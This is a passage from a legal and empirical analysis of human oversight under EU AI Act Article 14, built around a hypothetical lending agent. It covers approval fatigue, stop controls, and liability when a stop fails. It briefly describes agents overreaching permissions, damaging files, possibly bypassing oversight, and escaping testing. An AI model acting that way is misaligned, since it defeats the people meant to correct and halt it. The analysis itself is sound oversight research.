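The researchers describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm, rather than automation bias. The Commission summarized the study twice. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one. Both summaries are accurate, and they are consistent because people can ignore most of a system's recommendations and still fail to filter out its bias.

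The experiment is also relevant to the awareness duty in Article 14(4)(b), which concerns the overseer's own tendency to rely on the tool. The researchers warned participants in the generic group about the tool's bias instead, telling them that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. The warning was not enough to stop the AI's advice from shifting their choices against women. Everyone who used the generic AI received the warning, so the study can't show whether it helped at all.

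The study by Gaudeul and colleagues comes closer to the uses listed in Annex III than most research on oversight, because its participants made real lending and hiring decisions. But the stakes were a few euros, and participants compared two strangers instead of approving or refusing one. Twelve pairs are also too few to cause fatigue. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, but the researchers had trained it on the same pool of applicants, which probably inflated its accuracy. The study is good evidence about rejecting an output under point (d), but it gives no evidence about interrupting a system under point (e) because participants had no agent to stop.

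The thirteen participants in follow-up interviews and workshops saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Such feedback is especially hard to provide in lending, because a bank eventually finds out which approved borrowers fail to repay but never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid. A loan officer could therefore confirm wrongful refusals for years without finding out that they were mistakes.

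### How people supervise agents in practice

Evidence about agents comes mostly from programmers. The usual control is a prompt that asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found such prompts in 15 production systems, making them one of the two most common kinds of control in the industry products it surveyed.

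Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default needs the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, users approve 93% of the prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that users are inattentive, because a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless. To judge how well they oversee the agent, we would need to know how often they approve requests they should have refused.

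*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) measured how often people let an AI agent overreach. Participants dealt with an agent that attempted 18 actions, seven of which overreached. Those who had to decide on every action approved 96 of 238 overreaching requests, or 40%. Another group first wrote rules for which actions the system should allow, block or ask about. Their rules blocked 31 of 245 overreaching actions and allowed 15. The system asked participants about the remaining 199, and they approved 133, or 67%. In total, 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead in this group.

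The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 per person to about 11, but participants approved a larger share of the overreaching requests they saw. Loan officers trained for one narrow task might do better, though that advantage may fade after they have reviewed hundreds of files in a day. But a provider that relies on approval prompts as an oversight measure should not assume that people refuse most of the requests they should.

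Part of the problem is that some approval prompts give users too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents that damaged users' files. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt might ask for permission to run "python3 setup.py" without showing what the script will do. "Release letter 212?" would be similarly uninformative. The sample includes only failures, so it can't show how often review works.

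Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that users supervise an agent differently as they gain experience. New Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to Blockchain News, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5% for new users.

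These figures suggest that users move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. That would be fairly good news for Article 14, since point (e) depends on people interrupting. But the figures have other possible explanations. A user who approves every step can refuse at the prompt and has less need to interrupt, so some of the rise in interruptions follows from the switch to automatic approval. Anthropic cautions that manual approval is the default setting, so the shift may partly reflect users adjusting the product to their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to have trusted the tool from early on. And the interruption rate doesn't show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

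The coding data don't transfer easily to a bank. A programmer gave the agent the task, can run the code to check that it works, and can usually restore the previous version. A loan officer, by contrast, reviews a decision about somebody else, has no quick test for the right answer, and can't take back a letter once it's sent. The bank can also prohibit automatic approval, which a programmer working alone can switch on. But the coding data do show that people change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it, so a conformity assessment that describes how officers work in their first week may not describe how they work a year later.

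The software practitioners studied in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) set constraints in advance, follow the agent as it works, and review the result. How much of this they do depends on risk, trust and time pressure. The paper warns designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. So if an officer has approved fifty letters in a row, the interface should not offer to stop asking for approval.

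### Testing whether oversight works

Article 14(1) requires that people can *effectively* oversee the system. If an agent produces so many prompts that nobody reads them, the oversight meets neither the wording nor the aim of Article 14, though this is hard to prove. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) therefore concedes too much when it argues that a company that has people review everything an agent does complies with the wording but frustrates the aim.

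*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes two ways to test human oversight. An auditor can work through a checklist, which is cheap but may confirm only that a measure exists. Or researchers can have overseers monitor the system for a set period and record whether they detect bad outputs, override them correctly and intervene when they should. This tests whether oversight works, but it is expensive and requires expertise in studying human behaviour, and its results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test after updates or changes of staff.

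In a simple test of this kind for the lending agent, the software firm could hide 40 wrongful refusals among 400 test files and give them to loan officers at their normal pace. If the officers caught 30, their detection rate would be 75%. The firm could then introduce a fault that affects every file and measure how long the officers take to stop the agent. It can use AESIA's "forced error" mode for both parts. The Act doesn't specify whether 75% is enough, but the firm would at least know the rate and could test whether another interface raises it.

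Overseers sometimes have no agreed right answer against which to check for a failure. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider considers it fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. Suppose the tool selects four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which signals unfairness, but an overseer could reasonably judge the selection fair because the numbers are so small. The overseer also has to apply discrimination law, which involves more than the provider's threshold.

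Proving automation bias afterwards is even harder, because one bad decision rarely shows why the overseer made it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of oversight, including decision time stamps. A log in which an officer releases 50 refusals in four minutes would be strong evidence of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier also want the harmonised standards to refer to current research on automation bias, so that providers have to keep up with it.

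*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify in hindsight whatever it did. The paper suggests using a checklist first and an empirical test where the checklist leaves doubt. With a lending agent, however, there is doubt from the start. A small test before release, repeated at the first few banks, would cost little compared with the harm from one undetected fault.

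### The overseer as a "liability sponge"

If oversight fails this easily, the overseer is an obvious person to blame, a concern the legal scholar Melanie Fink raises in a commentary on Article 14. As Nannini and colleagues summarise her argument, the overseer risks becoming a "liability sponge" that absorbs responsibility for failures no overseer could realistically have prevented. Heavier oversight can then coincide with weaker safeguards elsewhere.

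Suppose, for example, that the lending agent's payslip reader misreads one document in fifty. The software firm can repair the reader or have loan officers check every figure. If the firm relies on the officers and a wrongful refusal gets through, an officer's name appears next to the mistake in the log, and the firm has less reason to repair the reader.

The Act partly counters this argument, because Article 9(5) puts better design ahead of human oversight. But the argument still shows why a signature is poor evidence of control. Anyone who treats an officer's approval as the cause of a wrongful refusal should first ask whether the officer had the time, information and authority to decide otherwise. In the earlier example, 72 seconds per file was too little time.

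### Whether an agent can be followed and halted

*Regulating AI Agents* raises a more basic objection than inattention, which is that paying attention may not help. It argues that Article 14(4) naively assumes that overseers can understand the relevant behaviour in real time and that it is technically feasible to halt an agent or reverse its actions. Agents may work faster than people can follow, start sub-agents and reach decisions that nobody can fully explain. A kill switch requires someone to anticipate the events that should trigger it. A rollback requires a defined safe state, and some actions can't be undone. Close supervision also costs money and removes much of the reason for using an agent.

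The objection about halting is the weaker part because it holds only for a switch that trips automatically, which needs triggers defined in advance. Under point (e), a person gives the command and can do so for a reason nobody foresaw. The orchestration layer can then block new actions without predicting them. A safe state also doesn't have to restore everything to how it was, as long as people can see where the system stopped and take over.

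Some actions can't be reversed, but point (d) applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the Act can't sensibly require the impossible. The provider has to control such actions before they happen.

The hard part for the overseer is understanding what the agent is doing. Suppose the lending agent makes 30 tool calls per application and handles 400 applications in an eight-hour day. That is 12,000 calls, or 25 a minute, which is more than any officer can read as they happen. A record of the calls also shows only what the agent did, not why. *Regulating AI Agents* is right on this point if oversight means following each step.

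Article 14(4)(a) doesn't require that, however. It requires overseers to be able to "duly monitor" the system's operation to detect anomalies, and they can do some of this by watching totals. They can notice that the refusal rate has doubled in an hour even if they can't follow the individual decisions. Totals won't reveal a single wrongful refusal or a fault that affects one applicant in a thousand. So the assumption behind Article 14(4) holds for large faults and for actions the provider has singled out for attention, but fails for much of the rest.

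### Oversight before and after a run

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) accept most of this diagnosis in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They argue that reviewing each action defeats the purpose of an agent, and that reviewing overall patterns is too coarse to prevent harms that become visible only afterwards. They propose moving much of the oversight to other times.

Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Before it starts, she writes what they call a **normative agenda**, which contains rules, constraints, the values behind them, and conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back to her. The agent works on its own within the agenda. Afterwards she compares the agent's record with the agenda and revises the agenda. If the agent has been declining meetings with a student as "low priority", no single refusal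 looks alarming, but she should notice the pattern in the record, and she can add that supervising students takes precedence.

The idea comes partly from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of how people supervise automated machinery. The supervisor plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long, so Baum and colleagues put more weight on planning and teaching before a run and learning after it. A person must still intervene during the run when the agenda's escalation conditions are met.

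An agenda for the lending agent might require it to ask for documents when an applicant's income is irregular, and never to refuse for that reason alone. It might also require the agent to hand the case back whenever two sources disagree about an applicant's identity. An officer would check a sample of the day's files against these rules each evening and look for patterns across the files each week.

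Participants in the permission experiment also set rules in advance, and more overreaching actions went ahead than when people decided on every action. The comparison isn't exact, since a list of permissions is much cruder than an agenda that someone revises after every inspection. Still, most of the damage came from actions that the rules had correctly sent to a person, who then approved them. Escalation conditions could fail in the same way if an officer receives the right case but doesn't examine it.

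Baum and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that written agendas and inspection records may create an illusion of control. They argue that their framework should make it easier to identify but can't rule it out. They also think that deployed agents don't yet meet their conditions, and that companies should defer high-risk uses that need this kind of oversight until agents do. Their advice to wait is persuasive for an agent with access to a whole inbox, but less so for one with six tools and a single task, because a bank already has lending rules it can state, and the firm can enforce many of them in ordinary code.

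### Confirmation before irreversible actions

Nannini and colleagues put more weight on oversight while the agent is acting. They distinguish reviewing actions afterwards, intervening as they happen, and monitoring the system continuously. A review can come too late if the agent has already sent a payment or a letter. They argue that a person must be able to intervene in real time if the provider's risk assessment shows that an irreversible action would leave an unacceptable risk. The provider could require confirmation before high-impact actions, build in an undo function where feasible, and let the deployer adjust which actions the agent may take alone.

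They read the condition "appropriate and proportionate" to mean that the risk assessment determines which actions need a prompt, not that every action needs one. They would also give more scrutiny to individual cases where a small error could change the decision, such as a credit score close to the cut-off.

This fits the evidence better than having an officer approve every refusal. If the system sends an officer only the 60 refusals closest to the cut-off, each gets eight minutes instead of 72 seconds. But a misread payslip can also produce a score far below the cut-off, and no one would check that refusal before it went out. The firm would need to add a random sample and cases where the agent's sources conflict. It would also have to justify sending the other letters without human confirmation, because AESIA generally recommends that a person intervene in every high-risk action.

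A model might also get around human oversight, so the confirmation step should be in software the model can't bypass.

### "During the period in which they are in use"

Article 14(1) requires that people can effectively oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use". These words could refer to each run of the agent or to the whole time the bank uses it, which may be years. "Period" suits the longer span better. On that reading, inspecting finished files each day and revising the rules between batches both fall within the period of use. Setting the rules before first use falls outside it, though those rules still constrain the agent during use.

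On this reading, anticipatory oversight can count towards Article 14(1), but it can't satisfy the whole article if it happens only before and after runs. Point (e) requires a person who can act while the agent is working, because nobody can intervene in or interrupt an operation that has finished. Baum and colleagues don't dispute this, and they match point (e) to controls outside the model that trigger a hand-off to a person, and to the ability to change the agenda.

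Triggers alone would not be enough. If the agent runs all night and calls an officer only when a preset condition occurs, the officer can't respond to a fault that nobody anticipated. *Regulating AI Agents* raises this objection, and it holds here. The system also needs live totals and a stop control that an officer can use without waiting for an alert.

Confirmation before irreversible actions fits the wording best, since it happens during use on either reading. But the words "can be effectively overseen" describe an ability, so they don't require someone to approve each action or watch the screen continuously. Nannini and colleagues argue that the article requires effective oversight in use, not just a design that allows for it. This overstates the provider's duty, because the provider builds the system and the bank staffs it, but it is about right when the article is read together with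 Article 26.

The Act has no obvious exception for providers of systems that make real-time intervention impossible, although the draft European standard has a clause on that situation. The firm would do better to slow the lending agent down enough for a person to intervene, for example with the ten-minute hold on letters.

### Who would do the work

Each approach asks something of both companies, though not in equal measure:

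| | Software firm | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| **Live monitoring and stop** | Totals, alerts and a working stop control | Someone on duty whenever the agent runs |
| **Rules before a run** | A way to state rules that the agent reliably follows, with tested limits | Writing the rules and the hand-back conditions |
| **Confirmation of selected actions** | The hold, the selection of cases and an informative prompt | Officers with enough time for each case |
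| **Inspection after a run** | Records that people can compare with the rules | Regular reading, and revising the rules |

Anticipatory oversight would move the most work to the bank. Baum and colleagues treat it as the deployer's practice by default. They see Article 26 as a possible legal basis, with matching design duties for the provider under Article 14. They insist that this oversight takes time and attention, and that the deployer must not treat these as optional. A bank that bought an agent to save labour may need people who can write lending policy in a form the agent follows, and others who read the agent's records every week.

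*Regulating AI Agents* doubts that the Act obliges the deployer to do any of this. It reads Article 26 as requiring competent overseers, passive monitoring and suspension when a risk arises, but not the measures that the provider has specified. This reading gives too little weight to Article 26(1), which requires the bank to follow the instructions for use. If they require weekly inspection, the bank has to inspect weekly. The criticism is stronger where the instructions are vague. A provider that writes only "review the agent's performance regularly" requires very little of the bank, and Article 26 doesn't supply the missing detail.

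Writing the rules may also make the bank a provider. Baum and colleagues leave open whether a deployer that sets the agenda makes a substantial modification and so becomes the provider. As with the lending cut-off, the bank does not become the provider if it stays within a range that the software firm has tested. If the bank writes a rule that ends the hand-back for conflicting identity records, it removes a safeguard that the firm's assessment relied on. The firm can avoid much of the doubt by setting a few hand-back conditions that no customer can switch off.

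## Who answers when a stop fails

Suppose that in March 2028 a loan officer sees the lending agent refusing too many people and presses the stop button. The agent keeps sending refusal letters, and another fifty applicants get one before the bank's IT department revokes the agent's access an hour later.

If a stop failed on an Annex III system today, nobody would have breached Article 14, because authorities cannot enforce it against those systems before 2 December 2027. The rules on fines formally started in August 2025, and ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for reporting serious incidents. But for a failed stop, both sets of rules depend on high-risk duties that don't apply yet.

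### Three possible causes

| Cause | What the logs would show | Main breach | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm built no working stop | The officer's signal arrives, but the agent keeps making tool calls | Software firm, Article 16(a) | Technical documentation, a repeat of the test |
| The officer lacked authority or training | No valid stop signal | Bank, Article 26(2) | Account settings, training records, instructions for use |
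| A supplier's component ignored the cancellation | The orchestration layer blocks new calls and sends a cancellation, but the tool carries on | Software firm, Article 16(a), and perhaps the supplier, Article 25(4) | The supply agreement, the supplier's own logs |

Telling these causes apart requires logs that show when the stop signal left the interface, when the orchestration layer blocked new calls, and when each tool acted. If only the platform company has these logs, the authority may have trouble getting them, because Article 21 lets it obtain logs from the provider only to the extent that the provider controls them.

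Article 16(a) requires the provider to ensure that its system meets the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. If the software firm never connected the button to the agent's loop, it has breached this duty. The firm must keep its technical documentation for ten years, so the authority can compare the tests the firm recorded with what the button does. The authority can also see the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient.

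A single failure doesn't prove that the design was bad. If the stop worked in 500 tests and failed because a server crashed, the authority would have to ask whether the firm should have built a backup. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient to faults, and a stop that depends on one server is a weak design for an agent that sends letters by itself.

In the second case, the button works, but the officer's account only lets her request a stop, which a manager must approve. If the firm's instructions were to give the officer on duty full stop rights, the bank has breached both Article 26(1) and Article 26(2). If the instructions left out that these rights are switched off by default, the firm has probably breached Article 13, but the bank is still in breach of Article 26(2).

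In the third case, the agent has handed the mail service fifty letters as one task. The mail service acknowledges the cancellation but sends all the letters anyway, which the Model Context Protocol allows. The software firm still answers to the authority, because it chose to hand over fifty letters at once to a service that did not guarantee cancellation. If the supplier had promised a working cancellation function, the firm had tested it, and an unannounced update then broke it, the firm may still be in breach, but its fine should be lower.

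It is less clear whether the supplier has breached the Act. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to *specify* the necessary assistance in a written agreement. If they never made one, both are in breach. A supplier that signs an agreement and then fails to provide the assistance has broken its contract, but it has arguably done what Article 25(4) literally requires. The provision's stated aim of enabling the provider "to fully comply" supports a broader reading, under which the supplier must also provide what it promised.

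### Corrective action and incident reports

The bank's financial supervisor will normally handle the case. Article 74(6) ties the supervisor's role to the system, so that role seems to cover the software firm too, even if no financial supervisor has dealt with the firm before.

Under Article 79, an authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the system doesn't comply with the Act, the authority must order the relevant company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. The company must fix every copy it has made available in the EU, so a failed stop at one bank can lead to repairs at all forty. If the company doesn't act, the authority can ban the system from the national market. Under Article 82, the authority can also order changes to a compliant system that still presents a risk, such as one whose stop rights are easy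 to misconfigure.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents. A failed stop counts as one only if it leads to a harm listed in Article 3(49). For a lender, that mainly means a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights. If the agent only misread payslips, the firm may not have to report the fifty refusals.

Article 14 is arguably such an obligation itself, since its aims include protecting fundamental rights. On that reading, however, a breach of almost any high-risk requirement could be a serious incident, and the word "serious" would mean little. The European Commission opened a consultation on such questions with *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). According to Latham & Watkins, the draft sets out the conditions for a serious incident and the duties of those involved.

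The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days at the latest. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement, which is roughly one that harms people in several member states.

The 15-day reporting period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the bank notices discrimination on 1 March but tells the firm only on 11 March, the firm has until 16 March to report under a strict reading. The mention of the deployer may instead apply only when the deployer has to report, but the firm would be unwise to rely on that.

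Under Article 73(6), the firm must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, such as by changing the code to repair the stop. It can disable the agent straight away and preserve a copy.

Applicants can complain to the authority under Article 85, and the authority must take complaints into account in its market surveillance. Article 87 applies EU whistleblower protection to people who report infringements of the Act. This could protect a loan officer for reporting that the stop button does nothing, but not for pressing it.

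### Fines, and the problem with suppliers

Article 99(4) allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is *higher*, for breaches of Article 16 or Article 26. For small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps, the limit is the *lower* of the two. If the software firm is a small company with a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine is €600,000. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion faces a maximum of €60 million.

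These are maximum fines, and member states write the detailed rules. Authorities must consider, among other things, how many people the infringement affected, whether it was negligent, and how responsible the company was given the measures it had taken. A company that gives an authority misleading information risks a separate fine. The loan officer is not an "operator" under the Act merely because she uses the agent for her employer, so the bank is fined, not her.

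The original Article 99(4) didn't list Article 25. In the Omnibus, the European Union added point (da), which covers the "obligations of providers and operators pursuant to Article 25(2) and (4)". This appears to leave a gap for suppliers of tools or components, because they are not included in Article 3(8), which defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor.

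The stronger argument is that suppliers are not covered, though there is a reasonable case that they are. Article 25(4) places duties only on the provider and the supplier, so for that paragraph "operators" adds little unless it means suppliers. But the opening words of Article 99(4) also refer to operators, and so does Article 99(1), which requires member states to set penalties. A court should hesitate to fine a company under a provision that does not clearly include it.

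The model company is also a provider under Article 3, so point (da), read literally, covers it but not the platform company or the mail service. Article 101 separately lets the Commission fine model companies, which leaves some doubt about who would act.

If point (da) doesn't cover other suppliers, the software firm can be fined for not having an agreement, but the platform company that refused to sign one cannot be fined. The firm's main remedy against a supplier is then a contract claim, which it can bring only if the two have a contract. This is a poor result, especially for small firms.

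### When the AI Office takes over

The Omnibus gives the AI Office exclusive competence over most systems built on a general-purpose model when both come from the same company or corporate group. This competence also covers systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Exceptions include Annex I products, critical infrastructure and systems that financial institutions themselves provide for their financial services.

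The AI Office would not supervise the software firm's agent, because the firm bought its model from another company. If the model company instead sold the bank a finished lending agent of its own, the AI Office would supervise the model company. The exception for financial institutions would not apply, because the bank only uses the agent. The bank would stay under national supervision, as recital 31 of the Omnibus confirms for deployers outside the provider's group.

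Two authorities could therefore investigate the same failed stop. The AI Office would examine whether the button worked, and the financial supervisor would examine whether the officer had the right to use it. If the supervisor suspects the model company is at fault, it can ask the AI Office to step in. The AI Office has up to four months to answer, but the bank can't wait that long to suspend use.

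The model company would report serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based. That country may not be the bank's, so the bank's notice to its own supervisor under Article 26(5) matters more in this case.

The AI Office has stronger powers than Article 99 alone provides. Under Article 75c, it can fine the companies it supervises for infringing *any* applicable provision of the Act. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until they comply with certain decisions. It can accept binding commitments instead of finding a breach and, as Orrick notes, may recover its costs if it does find one.

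A national authority may also need information about a model that one company made and another built into its system. If the authority can't complete its investigation without that information, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. This would help if the software firm blamed the model company for the failure.

### Product liability

None of these fines goes to the fifty applicants, and the Act gives them no right to compensation. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, gives injured people that right, but only for certain kinds of harm. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive covers products placed on the market after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

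The directive works best for physical harm. Suppose the stop on an AI-controlled insulin pump fails and the patient ends up in hospital. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. According to recital 13, software is a product even when a company supplies it over the internet, and AI system providers count as manufacturers.

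A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer of a defective component is liable alongside the pump's manufacturer if the component made the pump defective and was integrated or connected under the pump manufacturer's **control**. The 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, defined control as authorising the integration, an update or a modification. The final directive also counts a manufacturer's continuing ability to supply updates as control, so a pump maker can be liable if its later update breaks the stop.

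Proving a software fault is hard for a patient, and the directive helps in two ways:

- **Disclosure.** If the patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the logs, with protection for trade secrets.
- **Presumptions.** The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer doesn't disclose this evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use, or if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. The manufacturer can rebut all of these.

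A breach of Article 14 could therefore make a patient's claim much easier if the Act's requirements apply to the pump. Product Law Perspective (2026) also warns that a manufacturer's contracts cannot exclude or limit its liability to injured people.

Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports a concern from the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori about the defence that a product left the manufacturer's control against the manufacturer's will. Gori asks whether it is enough that an AI company did not want the incident, or whether one should examine what the company did to prevent it. This question matters for models that escape from testing, but the defence shouldn't help the software firm, because it sold its agent deliberately.

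But the directive doesn't cover a wrongly refused loan. It compensates individuals for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. If an applicant has to borrow elsewhere and pays €6,000 more in interest, the loss is purely economic. Under Recital 24, neither pure economic loss nor discrimination is enough by itself to create liability. An applicant who is diagnosed with depression after the refusal might have a claim, but would have to link the illness to the defect.

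### Claims left to national law

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made fault claims easier to prove through disclosure rules and a presumption of causation. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. National law therefore governs fault claims against deployers such as the bank, and recital 9 of the Product Liability Directive leaves such claims intact.

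An applicant who sues the bank for fault will usually have to show that the bank did something wrong and that she would otherwise have got the loan. Many of the fifty might have been refused anyway. Article 86 of the AI Act gives her a right to an explanation of the agent's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides one. That may help her show that she would have got the loan, but it doesn't give her the bank's training records. National courts will also have to decide whether a breach of Article 26 can support a claim for damages.

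The applicant's chances of compensation depend heavily on why the stop failed. If the officer lacked the authority to stop the system, the bank is an obvious defendant. If the software firm supplied a stop button that didn't work, the bank may have done everything right. The applicant has no contract with the firm, and many national laws restrict claims for purely economic loss outside a contract, so she could have nobody to recover from.

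Other laws may fill part of the gap. She can claim compensation under the GDPR if the refusal was an unlawful automated decision, or under equal-treatment law if it was discriminatory. Article 110 adds the AI Act to the EU directive on representative actions, so consumer organisations can sue over infringements that harm consumers collectively. This gives them a procedure, but any compensation still needs a basis in other law.

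If the bank pays, it can try to recover the money from the software firm, and the firm can try to recover it from the platform company. Each claim depends on the contract between the two companies. If the bank pays €200,000 and the firm's contract with the platform company caps liability at €50,000, the firm could be left with the other €150,000, even if the platform's cancellation function caused the whole failure.
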